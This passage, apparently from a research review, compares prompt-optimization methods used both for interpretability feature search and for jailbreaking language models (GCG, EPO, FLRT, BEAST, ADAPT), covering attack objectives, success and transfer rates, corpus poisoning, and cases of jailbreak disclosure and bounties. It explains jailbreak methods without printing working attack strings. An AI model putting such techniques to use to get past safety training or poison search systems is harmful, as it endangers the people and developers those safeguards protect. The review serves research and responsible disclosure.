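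Models can learn to ignore small false readings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that a learned negative bias can act as a threshold, which works as long as the total interference stays small. With a threshold of 2, the reading of 1.8 in this example has no effect. Interference rarely builds up in ordinary text because most features are inactive most of the time.

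A search can make this interference build up. If a prompt contains both B and C at a strength of 3, its activation is (3.6, 0) and the reading for A is 3.6, well above the threshold. A text containing only A, at a strength of 3.6, has exactly the same activation, so neither an SAE nor a later layer could use the activation to tell the two texts apart. A feature search that found this prompt would register a strong activation of A, but a researcher reading the prompt would see a text about B and C.

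Elhage and colleagues had already measured a link between superposition and attacks in very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the best attack should look like. To make a simple classifier choose class k over class j, an attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

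w_i · (w_k − w_j),

where w_i is the direction for class i.

If A, B and C are classes, an attacker might want an input of class B to register as A. The difference A − B is (0.4, −0.8), so the formula gives changes of 0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0.88 for C. Most of the change goes into C, which seems irrelevant. Applying 0.4 times this change to an input with B at a strength of 1 gives 0.16 of A, 0.84 of B and 0.35 of C. The readings are then about 0.88 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.21 for C, so the classifier chooses A, although the input still contains far more of B than of anything else.

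In toy networks, attacks found by gradient search closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the features in the training data were independent. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data had led the networks to arrange their features similarly. Language models learn from similar text, so this could help explain why some jailbreaks transfer between them.

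The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten classes and compressed their representations into fewer dimensions. With two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89, but the classifier's accuracy was only 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial vulnerability but isn't the only cause.

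They did not test language models, where a search has to change whole tokens and can't add a little of feature C at will. Cardoso and colleagues note that SAE latents also interfere with each other, especially in prompts with lower activations. That may be one reason human raters in the ADAPT study could interpret most of the prompts with very high activations.

### Synthetic and natural images

Researchers have tested more directly on image models whether optimized inputs help people predict what a unit does. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people either images optimized for a unit or natural images from a dataset that strongly activate it, then asked which of two new images would activate the unit more. Optimized images helped, with participants choosing correctly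 82% of the time compared with 50% for guessing, but natural images helped more, at 92%.

The test images were natural, which probably favored natural examples, but most users of an explanation want to predict responses to natural images anyway.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) altered image networks so that feature visualization produced pictures unrelated to what the units normally respond to, while the networks' behavior on natural images stayed almost the same. They also found that unaltered networks process optimized images quite differently from natural ones, much as OPT processed AutoPrompt's prompts differently from natural text. It is therefore safer to treat an optimized image or text as a source of hypotheses than as an explanation.

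### Telling a shortcut from an artifact

Some odd prompts are informative shortcuts, such as EPO's use of the medical sense of "rash". Others are artifacts, which raise the score through a combination that almost never appears in ordinary text, as with B and C in the example above.

Graham and colleagues read the outputs to tell real patterns from artifacts, and they discourage artifacts with cross-entropy limits that favor fluent text. But a person can easily find meaning in an artifact. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns even in the top sentences for random directions. The cross-entropy limits can also reject a real pattern that looks strange.

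Comparing an optimized prompt with random strings of the same length is a useful control because it tests whether the effect comes from the prompt's particular tokens. Running the search on an untrained network tests whether the effect depends on what the model learned. But an artifact of superposition would pass both tests, because it needs particular tokens and a trained model.

A better test is to remove tokens one at a time to find which part of the prompt matters, then put that part into ordinary sentences. SAGE and DAFI already test their explanations on newly written text in this way. In the two-dimensional example, ordinary sentences about B alone or C alone would give readings of at most 1.8 at the same strengths, below the threshold, which would show the researcher that B and C work only in combination. Ordinary sentences about A would pass the threshold. Researchers with access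 to the model's internals can also block the route that the optimized prompt uses, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, and check whether natural text that activates the same feature also depends on that route.

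## Methods moved from one use to the other

Researchers have moved search methods between interpretability and red-teaming for years. These cases are the most direct evidence of whether progress on one use helps with the other, although nobody designed them to test this.

### A sequence of borrowing

Methods were already moving between the two uses before GCG. GCG is based on AutoPrompt, a tool for finding out what knowledge a model contains, and AutoPrompt was based on an earlier attack.

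In January 2024, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar then published EPO, which applies GCG's search to features. They also took EPO's fluency penalty from research on adversarial prompts, which usually fixed the penalty's strength in advance. They predicted that EPO would be useful for attacks.

Six months later, *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) introduced a jailbreak method called Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming, which only partly confirms the prediction. The method has a fluency penalty like EPO's but drops EPO's main new idea, a population of prompts with different penalty strengths. Instead, it uses a single strength and, borrowing from another attack, keeps a buffer of the best candidates so far.

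Researchers studying features then borrowed from attack methods again. Graham and colleagues built both of their ContextBench methods on EPO, and Cardoso and colleagues assembled ADAPT largely from parts of attack algorithms.

| Method | Date | Use | Ideas it borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 2020 | Finding out what a model knows | The gradient estimate from attacks on classifiers |
| GCG | 2023 | Jailbreaks | AutoPrompt's shortlists |
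| EPO | January 2024 | Features | GCG's search and the fluency penalty |
| FLRT | July 2024 | Jailbreaks | The fluency penalty, and BEAST's way of proposing tokens |
| EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting | 2025 | Features | EPO's search |
| ADAPT | 2025 | Features | GCG's swaps, BEAST's beam search and FLRT's logit-swap |

Cardoso and colleagues say that FLRT's ways of editing a prompt are easy to transfer to features. They added these edits to the version of EPO in their benchmark. Half the time, this version made a gradient-guided swap. Otherwise, it inserted a token, deleted one, or swapped in one to which the model assigned a high probability (a logit-swap). It still did worse than plain GCG on most latents. ADAPT, which uses the logit-swap in about half its rounds, did much better, but it differs from GCG in several other ways. The best evidence for the logit-swap itself is that it found helpful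 tokens that the gradient had ranked low.

Ideas often moved because the same people worked on both problems. EPO and FLRT share two authors, and Stepan Shabalin, who led the first test of EPO on SAE latents, also co-wrote the report on the 2024 backdoor competition. Methods seem to spread more slowly where fewer people overlap. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, give the example of corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds passages to a document collection so that a search system will return them. Researchers there still mostly use weaker optimizers than jailbreakers do, although the optimization problem is the same.

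### How FLRT works

GCG scores a prompt on how well it makes the model open its reply with agreement. Thompson and Sklar found that Llama 2 and Phi-3, which were among the harder open models to jailbreak in 2024, could begin by agreeing and then refuse, even when the prompt had a nearly perfect score. This was especially common when the search had put part of the required reply into the prompt and the model just repeated it.

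The required opening could also be one the model would hardly ever write. For one harmful request, Llama 3 8B gave "Here" a probability of about 4 in a million as the first word of its reply, and "Sure" about 8 in a quadrillion. Finding a prompt that produces "Sure" is much harder, with no obvious benefit.

FLRT searches for text that makes the target model (the "student") respond like a less restricted copy of itself (the "teacher") instead of giving a stock reply. The teacher, which answers harmful requests, sees the plain request, while the student sees the request with the optimized text around it.

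One version of the objective compares the two models' predictions. At each point in a reply that the copy has written, let p(x) be the copy's probability that token x comes next and q(x) the target's. The search minimizes the average over the reply of

−Σ p(x) log q(x),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the copy gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and then writes the first of them. The formula yields 0.94 if the target gives the same three probabilities, and 1.55, which is worse, if the target gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. GCG would score the second case as better, because it uses only the probability of the word that was written. When the search matches the whole distribution, it doesn't have to force exact words, and every token of the reply carries more information about what a compliant model would do.

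The other version minimizes the squared distance between the two models' activations at one layer while they process the reply. This objective gives an attack a target inside the model, as in a feature search.

FLRT still optimizes directly for the first few tokens of the reply, but it does not reward raising a token's probability above 60%. This focuses the search more on tokens that are still unlikely.

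The fluency penalty caused trouble of its own. When Thompson and Sklar penalized only the target's cross-entropy, the search repeated the same token dozens of times, or found nonsense that the model happened to consider predictable. One such prompt had a perplexity of just 17.6. They therefore averaged the cross-entropy over several models, since nonsense that looks predictable to one model seldom looks predictable to two or three. They also added a penalty for repetition, in which a token that appears n times costs

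(n − 1)^1.5,

multiplied by a constant. Two appearances cost 1 and five cost 8. The penalty is crude, because it also discourages ordinary words such as "the".

At each step, FLRT inserts, deletes or replaces a token at a random position, or adds one at the end. It samples new tokens from a language model's predictions, as BEAST does, so it does not need GCG's gradient to choose them. Longer prompts reached better scores.

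### What FLRT achieved in 2024

On the AdvBench requests, FLRT succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 2 7B, compared with 56% for GCG and 67% for the best earlier fluent method. Its prompts had an average perplexity of 33, while GCG's exceeded 100,000. The success rates are only loosely comparable, because Thompson and Sklar used GPT-4o as the judge and other papers had used various tests, including checks for stock phrases. The runs that reached 96% left out the repetition penalty and the averaging over several models. The prompts often repeated tokens, so their low perplexity overstates how natural they were.

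Thompson and Sklar then optimized a single prompt on ten requests and three models at once, and tested it on new requests.

| Model | Used in the search | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 90% |
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Yes | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 69% |
| Three GPT-4 models | No | 12% to 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 3% |

The result for Llama 3 8B is the most informative. When Thompson and Sklar ran FLRT directly on that model, with a separate prompt for each request, it succeeded 93% of the time. Using separate prompts makes the task easier, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 90 percentage points. FLRT worked on Llama 3 8B even though the prompts it had found on other models did not. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

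### ADAPT's case against transfer

Cardoso and colleagues argue that most prompt optimization methods don't suit feature search. One reason is that a jailbreak can justify hours of computing, but a search for a single latent has to be quick. They therefore rule out methods that depend on calls to commercial models, exhaustive tree searches or extra training.

How much this matters depends on how many latents a researcher wants to study. The smallest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have about 16,000 latents. Covering one of these SAEs on a single GPU would take about 15 days at ADAPT's 80 seconds per latent, and more than five months at FLRT's 15 minutes per request, which was measured on a faster GPU. But a researcher who cares about ten latents related to deception could search for all of them in two and a half hours, even at FLRT's rate. EPO-Assist showed that occasional calls to a commercial model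 are also affordable.

Cardoso and colleagues also point out that attackers can use what they know about jailbreaks to narrow the search, whereas latents play too many different roles for any such shortcut. Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments show how much this knowledge can contribute. On Gemma 3 12B, a well-known handwritten jailbreak template with meaningless filler inside scored 72% on their measure of jailbreak success without any optimization, compared with 2% for the filler alone. Optimizing the text inside the template added at most about six points when they used one request per search. An attack paper that combines a good template with a new optimizer can therefore report a high success rate that comes almost entirely from the template, which would not help with latents.

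Researchers who study features have a rough equivalent of the template. They start from a latent's maximally activating examples, which can mislead them when those examples are unrepresentative.

The last reason concerns surrogate models, which attackers use in place of a target they cannot inspect. Latents are specific to one model, so no other model can serve as a surrogate. This matters little to feature researchers, because anyone who can measure a latent already has access to the model's internals and doesn't need a surrogate.

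A better way of choosing tokens for jailbreaks may also work on latents. None of these arguments implies that it would fail, and most of ADAPT's moves came from attacks. Some of those moves needed changes, such as letting BEAST's beam search insert tokens in the middle of a prompt.

### Comparing GCG and BEAST on both tasks

BEAST seems to be far behind GCG on jailbreaks but nearly level with it on features, although the same optimizers should do well on both tasks if the tasks reward the same kind of search. In Thompson and Sklar's comparison on Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests and BEAST on 12%. In the ADAPT study, GCG did better on 56.4% of latents and BEAST on the other 43.6%.

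Differences between the tasks may explain this. BEAST can only use tokens to which the model assigns high probability in context. That restriction may matter little when a latent responds to an ordinary word, but it could seriously hinder attacks on safety training, which probably covers natural text better than gibberish.

However, this comparison is only weak evidence. A success rate measures how often an attack crosses a threshold, whereas a method may win on a latent by a tiny margin. The models also differed in size and training. GCG's 56% is the same figure that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, using their own way of judging success, so the two jailbreak results probably don't come from a single controlled test.

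The amount of computing differed even more. At its published settings for jailbreaks, BEAST tests 225 strings for each token it adds, while a full GCG run tests 256,000 strings. Cardoso and colleagues gave BEAST 4,096 tests per token, or about 41,000 in total, and limited GCG to 9,600. BEAST therefore had far fewer tests than GCG in the jailbreak study but about four times as many in Cardoso and colleagues' study, which could explain the whole difference in results.

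### Rankings with equal computing

Ben-Tov and Sharif come closest to a proper test. They ran 14 optimizers in one software framework and limited each to roughly the compute of one original GCG run. The targets were four open models, including Gemma 3 12B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Each optimizer ran three times per model on each of 15 harmful requests, and Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimizers by the best score they reached on GCG's usual objective.

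The two highest-ranked methods were variants of GCG. PAL, with an average rank of about 3, slightly changes how GCG samples candidates, and MAC, at about 3.5, carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds. GCG itself averaged about 4.5. BEAST ranked in the lower part of the list, although it stopped after using less than a tenth of the allowed compute.

RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5, which was not significantly different from GCG's. This fits the evidence from latents that the gradient is a noisy guide. But PAL ranked about two places above RAL, so the gradient does seem to help.

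They then repeated the comparison on corpus poisoning. The search systems in this experiment use an embedding model to turn each passage and query into a vector, and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Each optimizer added text to a passage to make its vector point in the same direction as the average vector of a set of queries. The optimizers' ranking on four embedding models had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on jailbreaks, and PAL, MAC and GCG again ranked highest.

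Corpus poisoning resembles feature search more than jailbreaking does. An SAE latent also measures how far a vector inside a model points in a particular direction, so a high correlation here makes it more likely that the ranking would hold for latents too. An important difference is that a latent is exactly zero on most text, so a search that uses only the latent's final value gets no signal of progress until a prompt passes the latent's threshold.

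The correlation may also be misleadingly high. HotFlip, the oldest method, makes swaps without testing them and would probably do badly on any task. Agreement about weak methods raises the correlation without showing that small improvements carry over. Ben-Tov and Sharif provide better evidence that they do. They combined PAL and MAC because of the two methods' success on jailbreaks, and the combination had the best average rank on both tasks, though its lead over either method alone was too small to be statistically significant on either task.

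The ranking was less stable in short searches. At a thirtieth of the full computing limit, its correlation with the ranking at the full limit was only 0.58. BEAST and the other beam search did relatively better at low limits because they improved quickly and then stopped improving. A thirtieth of an original GCG run is about 8,500 tests, close to the 9,600 that GCG was allowed on each latent in the ADAPT study. BEAST's strong performance on latents is therefore roughly what we would expect from the jailbreak results for searches of that length.

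### Which parts of a method carry over

Of the things researchers can borrow, optimizers have the best record. GCG's way of choosing swaps has worked on chatbots, neurons, SAE latents and embedding models. The algorithms that *Claudini*'s agents designed for producing random tokens also worked well for prompt injection.

Objectives are more closely tied to the task. GCG's target reply doesn't apply to a latent, and a latent's activation doesn't indicate whether a reply is harmful. FLRT's objective, which is to imitate a less restricted copy of the model, seems useful for attacks in general. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tested eight changes to a standard jailbreak search on Gemma 3 12B, this one raised the median success on new requests by a factor of more than 1.5. Feature researchers have no obvious use for the objective in its original form, because they don't usually have a copy of the model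 that already shows the behavior they are looking for. If they did, as when an auditor compares a model before and after some training, they could use the same objective to search for text that makes the two versions behave alike, though nobody seems to have tried this.

The fluency penalty moved easily from one use to the other, but its purpose changed. In EPO, it was meant to produce prompts that people could interpret, while attackers use it to get past perplexity filters. Some lessons apply to both uses, such as the need to guard against repetition. Thompson and Sklar also found that long prompts initialized with random tokens turned into patches of different languages, because each edit improved fluency only locally. They fixed this by starting from an empty prompt or from real text. Saini and colleagues later got the same benefit by starting their sycophancy prompts from real text.

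A search can produce a sequence of tokens that no typed text would yield, because converting the tokens to text and back gives different tokens. Such a sequence is useless against a commercial chatbot. It can still activate a latent, but the researcher would learn about an input that no user could type.

The text a search finds carries over least. FLRT's universal prompt worked on few of the models it wasn't optimized for, and a prompt that activates a latent in one model has no defined target in another. Studying jailbreak strings has still helped interpretability researchers, especially in learning how refusal fails.

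Attackers could in principle use knowledge of a model's internal directions, since a search can target the refusal direction instead of a stock reply. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found that such objectives made an older model avoid stock refusals more often but seldom led to harmful answers, and Ben-Tov and Sharif saw no consistent gain from adding one to a standard search. One possible reason is that a prompt can lower the measured activation along the refusal direction without making the model comply, just as a feature search can raise a latent's activation with text that doesn't contain the concept. These objectives also require white-box access, and someone who has it can interfere with refusal inside the model and has less need of a jailbreak prompt.

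A good internal direction has helped auditors more. For example, a probe's direction brought Graham and colleagues' search much closer to a planted audit trigger. How much a direction helps can therefore vary by task, depending on whether it captures what the searcher is looking for.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study seems to rank the same optimizers on both latents and jailbreaks with equal compute. Cardoso and colleagues tested optimizers only on latents. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test on latents, and they left out EPO and ADAPT, the two optimizers designed for latents.

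The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Gemma 3 is a suitable model because it has safety training, a published set of SAEs and an existing jailbreak ranking. Ben-Tov and Sharif's software already includes an objective that pushes activations toward a chosen direction, so researchers would mainly need to add the latents and the missing optimizers. Every method should get the same prompt length, the same starting text where it uses any, and no handwritten template. Researchers should limit the amount of arithmetic each method can do, rather than its rounds or candidates, and report the ranking at several limits, from the 80 seconds that suit a feature search to the length of a full GCG run.

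A correlation between the two rankings would be hard to interpret without a baseline. Researchers could split the jailbreak requests in half and measure how well the rankings on the two halves agree, then do the same with the latents. If the rankings agree about as well between tasks as within each task, the choice of task has little effect on how the optimizers rank. Researchers should also check that better scores lead to better results. For jailbreaks, a judge could read the full replies. For latents, they could test whether explanations written from the optimized prompts predict a latent's response to new text.

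A second stage would measure progress more directly than a ranking can. One team would improve an optimizer using only jailbreaks, another would improve the same optimizer using only latents, and each would then test its version on the other task. Coding agents like those in *Claudini* could do much of this work under identical conditions. The tests would measure how much of an improvement carries over. For example, half of a gain on latents might also appear on jailbreaks. FLRT is the main documented case so far of a method moving from latents to jailbreaks, but it changed the objective, the edits and the fluency penalty all at once, so it is unclear how much of its success came from EPO.

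## Cases of publication and disclosure

Anyone who improves a search method has to decide what to release and whom to tell first. If they release the algorithm or its code, other people can search for new prompts on new models. A prompt found by the search can be used immediately, but only on models that are still vulnerable to it.

### Five search papers

Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023, with their code and the AdvBench requests. Before publishing, they told the companies whose closed models they had attacked, and expected some of the paper's examples to stop working as a result. They justified full disclosure by arguing that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any determined team would have found it. They thought the immediate harm would be small because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, but they expected the risk to grow as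 more people used language models.

Their warning helped the companies block particular strings, but anyone with the code and an open model could make new ones. Attacking a closed model would still have depended on transfer, which was unreliable in later tests.

Thompson and colleagues released EPO in early 2024 with code and a companion web page. They had used it to study an open Pythia model, so there was no commercial product to fix. Two of them later adapted it for jailbreaks in FLRT. Those two would have known about EPO even if it had never been published, so FLRT is poor evidence that releasing interpretability tools helps attackers.

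FLRT mainly targeted open models, for which advance notice achieves less. Meta can train its next Llama model differently, but it can't change the copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded.

The ContextBench paper names jailbreaking as a possible misuse of its methods and says that its backdoor tests used only research models. This means the experiments put no deployed product at risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk of misuse elsewhere, since EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting can run on any open model.

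*Claudini* released the attack algorithms that its coding agents had designed, along with the older methods and the evaluation code. Such a collection is useful to agents as well as people, since the paper's own agent did much better with it than without it. The older methods were already public, but putting them in one tested framework made them easier to build on.

### Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking paper

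Developers also publish attacks on their own models. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which describes an attack that fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The attack needs no search over tokens. It became practical because developers had greatly expanded their models' context windows.

Anthropic had already described the attack in confidence to other AI companies and to academics, and had put some defenses in place. One defense, which checks and modifies a prompt before the model reads it, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. An academic team can warn a company but can't install a defense like this before publishing.

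Anthropic said it published the attack because it was simple enough that others would probably discover it soon, and because wider knowledge of it could speed up work on defenses. Anthropic also thought that the models of 2024 did not yet pose catastrophic risks, so it was better to deal with such attacks before more dangerous models arrived. That last reason applied to the models of 2024, and Anthropic could decide differently about a similar attack on a more capable model.

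### The suspension of Fable 5

The most disruptive case so far began with a private report. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or replies that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

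Two days later, on Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

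The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Axios's sources said the report showed a jailbreak reaching parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a similar threat because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. The administration was therefore concerned about the model's underlying capabilities as well as this particular way around its safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem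 or paused access.

Anthropic objected that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Its statement that night said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement left out. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

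Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake. The most detailed outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty program. After reading the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask and that AI models need to answer.

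The government had presented the order as temporary. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. On June 26 the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and public access returned on July 1.

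Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the change made little difference to what users could obtain for this task. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable 5 could still find them too, because the classifier screens requests without changing the model's abilities. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 also held up well in FAR.AI's July tests, which were independent of both Anthropic and the government.

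The case shows that a government may react to a jailbreak before anyone publishes it. Amazon reported the jailbreak to officials privately, and Anthropic first described the technique publicly in a statement on June 12. By then, nobody outside Anthropic could try it on Fable 5. The case is not evidence about optimized prompts, because the technique was an ordinary request in plain English.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

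The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, which had no accepted measure. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It outlined the criteria on June 30 and published a fuller draft shortly after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4: informational, low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

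A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same thing | The output matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
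| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum of the scores gives an initial level. Assessors can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no fix in the near term, or if it has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak in that report would presumably be CJS-0 too.

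Publication directly affects the discoverability axis. Suppose that a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponization, and that a trusted researcher has reported it privately. Its discoverability score can be 0, for a total of 7. If the researcher then posts the technique online, discoverability rises to its maximum, d, and the total becomes 7 + d. The other scores stay the same because the technique hasn't changed. Ease of weaponization doesn't rise, for instance, because the draft measures it starting when the attacker already has the technique. Whether the level also rises depends on how close the total was to the next level.

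Rating a jailbreak as more severe once it is public is a reasonable way to measure immediate danger, since more people can use it. But Anthropic plans to respond faster to more severe jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one privately may get a slower response than one who posts it, and a researcher who feels ignored can raise the rating by going public.

The rule is also hard to apply to a technique that is very easy to find but has only been reported privately. The draft's description gives full marks to anything that might as well be public and zero to anything that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. For example, a plain request to fix flaws in some code could qualify for either score.

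An optimized prompt can be much harder to discover than the algorithm that produced it. GCG is public, but a string that works on a particular closed model may be known to only one team, and others may be unable to find it without the model's weights. Treating the string as public because GCG is public would overstate the danger. The distinction matters much less for an open model, since anyone with the code and enough compute can run the search.

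The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic described it as an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate flaws in ordinary software. The Forum's criteria include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble axes of the CJS scale.

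### Bounties and reporting channels

To keep a jailbreak confidential, a trusted reporter needs somewhere to report it. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, reviewed the options in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026). They wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

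Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must be accepted into the program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the submission by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside the program without Anthropic's consent.

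The program Anthropic set up for Fable 5 after the suspension has much looser terms. It runs on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and covers only cyber jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. Researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other companies about the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programs to outside pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are at least as dangerous as cyber ones.

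The right to tell other companies is especially important for optimized prompts, because a string that works on one model can also work on others. Zou and colleagues were able to warn several companies about the same attack. A researcher who submitted a similar finding to one of today's weapons bounties might not be free to do so, because the agreements don't clearly permit it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google says this is because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to use these buttons to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad reply. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper wrote to in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak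 that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Companies can also tell each other what they learn. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, and the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks and adversarial inputs as examples. Outside researchers are not parties to the agreement. The closest thing they have to a shared channel is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that a group of US universities released in July 2026. It sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. The center tells all affected companies, gives them time to prepare a fix, and then publishes an advisory. FLARE-AI is still at an early stage, and it will work only if AI companies respond to the reports.

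### Evidence of harm from publication

Publishing an attack can leave a model exposed if its developer does nothing. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a public jailbreak developed for its predecessor, and the jailbreak worked unchanged. Low-skill attacks on the model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek had evidently not fixed the jailbreak after it became public, although it might have ignored a private report too.

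The harm a published technique can do depends heavily on how well developers defend against it. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, random combinations of known techniques cheaply broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tests measure what an attacker could do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports of actual misuse, including reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They do not trace either case to a research paper. Even if someone did, the attackers might have found another method without the paper, especially since handwritten jailbreaks are easy to find. It is similarly hard to tell whether releasing GCG caused harm, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done if Zou and colleagues had kept it private, and the companies were changing their models' safety training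 at the same time.

The absence of a known attack based on GCG or EPO doesn't show that publishing them was harmless either. Someone who uses a jailbreak successfully has good reason to hide it, and only the developers of commercial chatbots can see what people type into them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could count how often a technique appears in requests before and after a paper describes it. It would have to start counting within 30 days of publication, because after that the earlier requests would be gone.

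## Arguments about what should be published

Researchers who release attack methods usually argue that a model's weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes about them. *Claudini* defends its release this way, adding that silence only helps attackers, who would find the weaknesses anyway. Researchers who favor restraint reply that some weaknesses have no quick fix, and that developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

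### The case for openness

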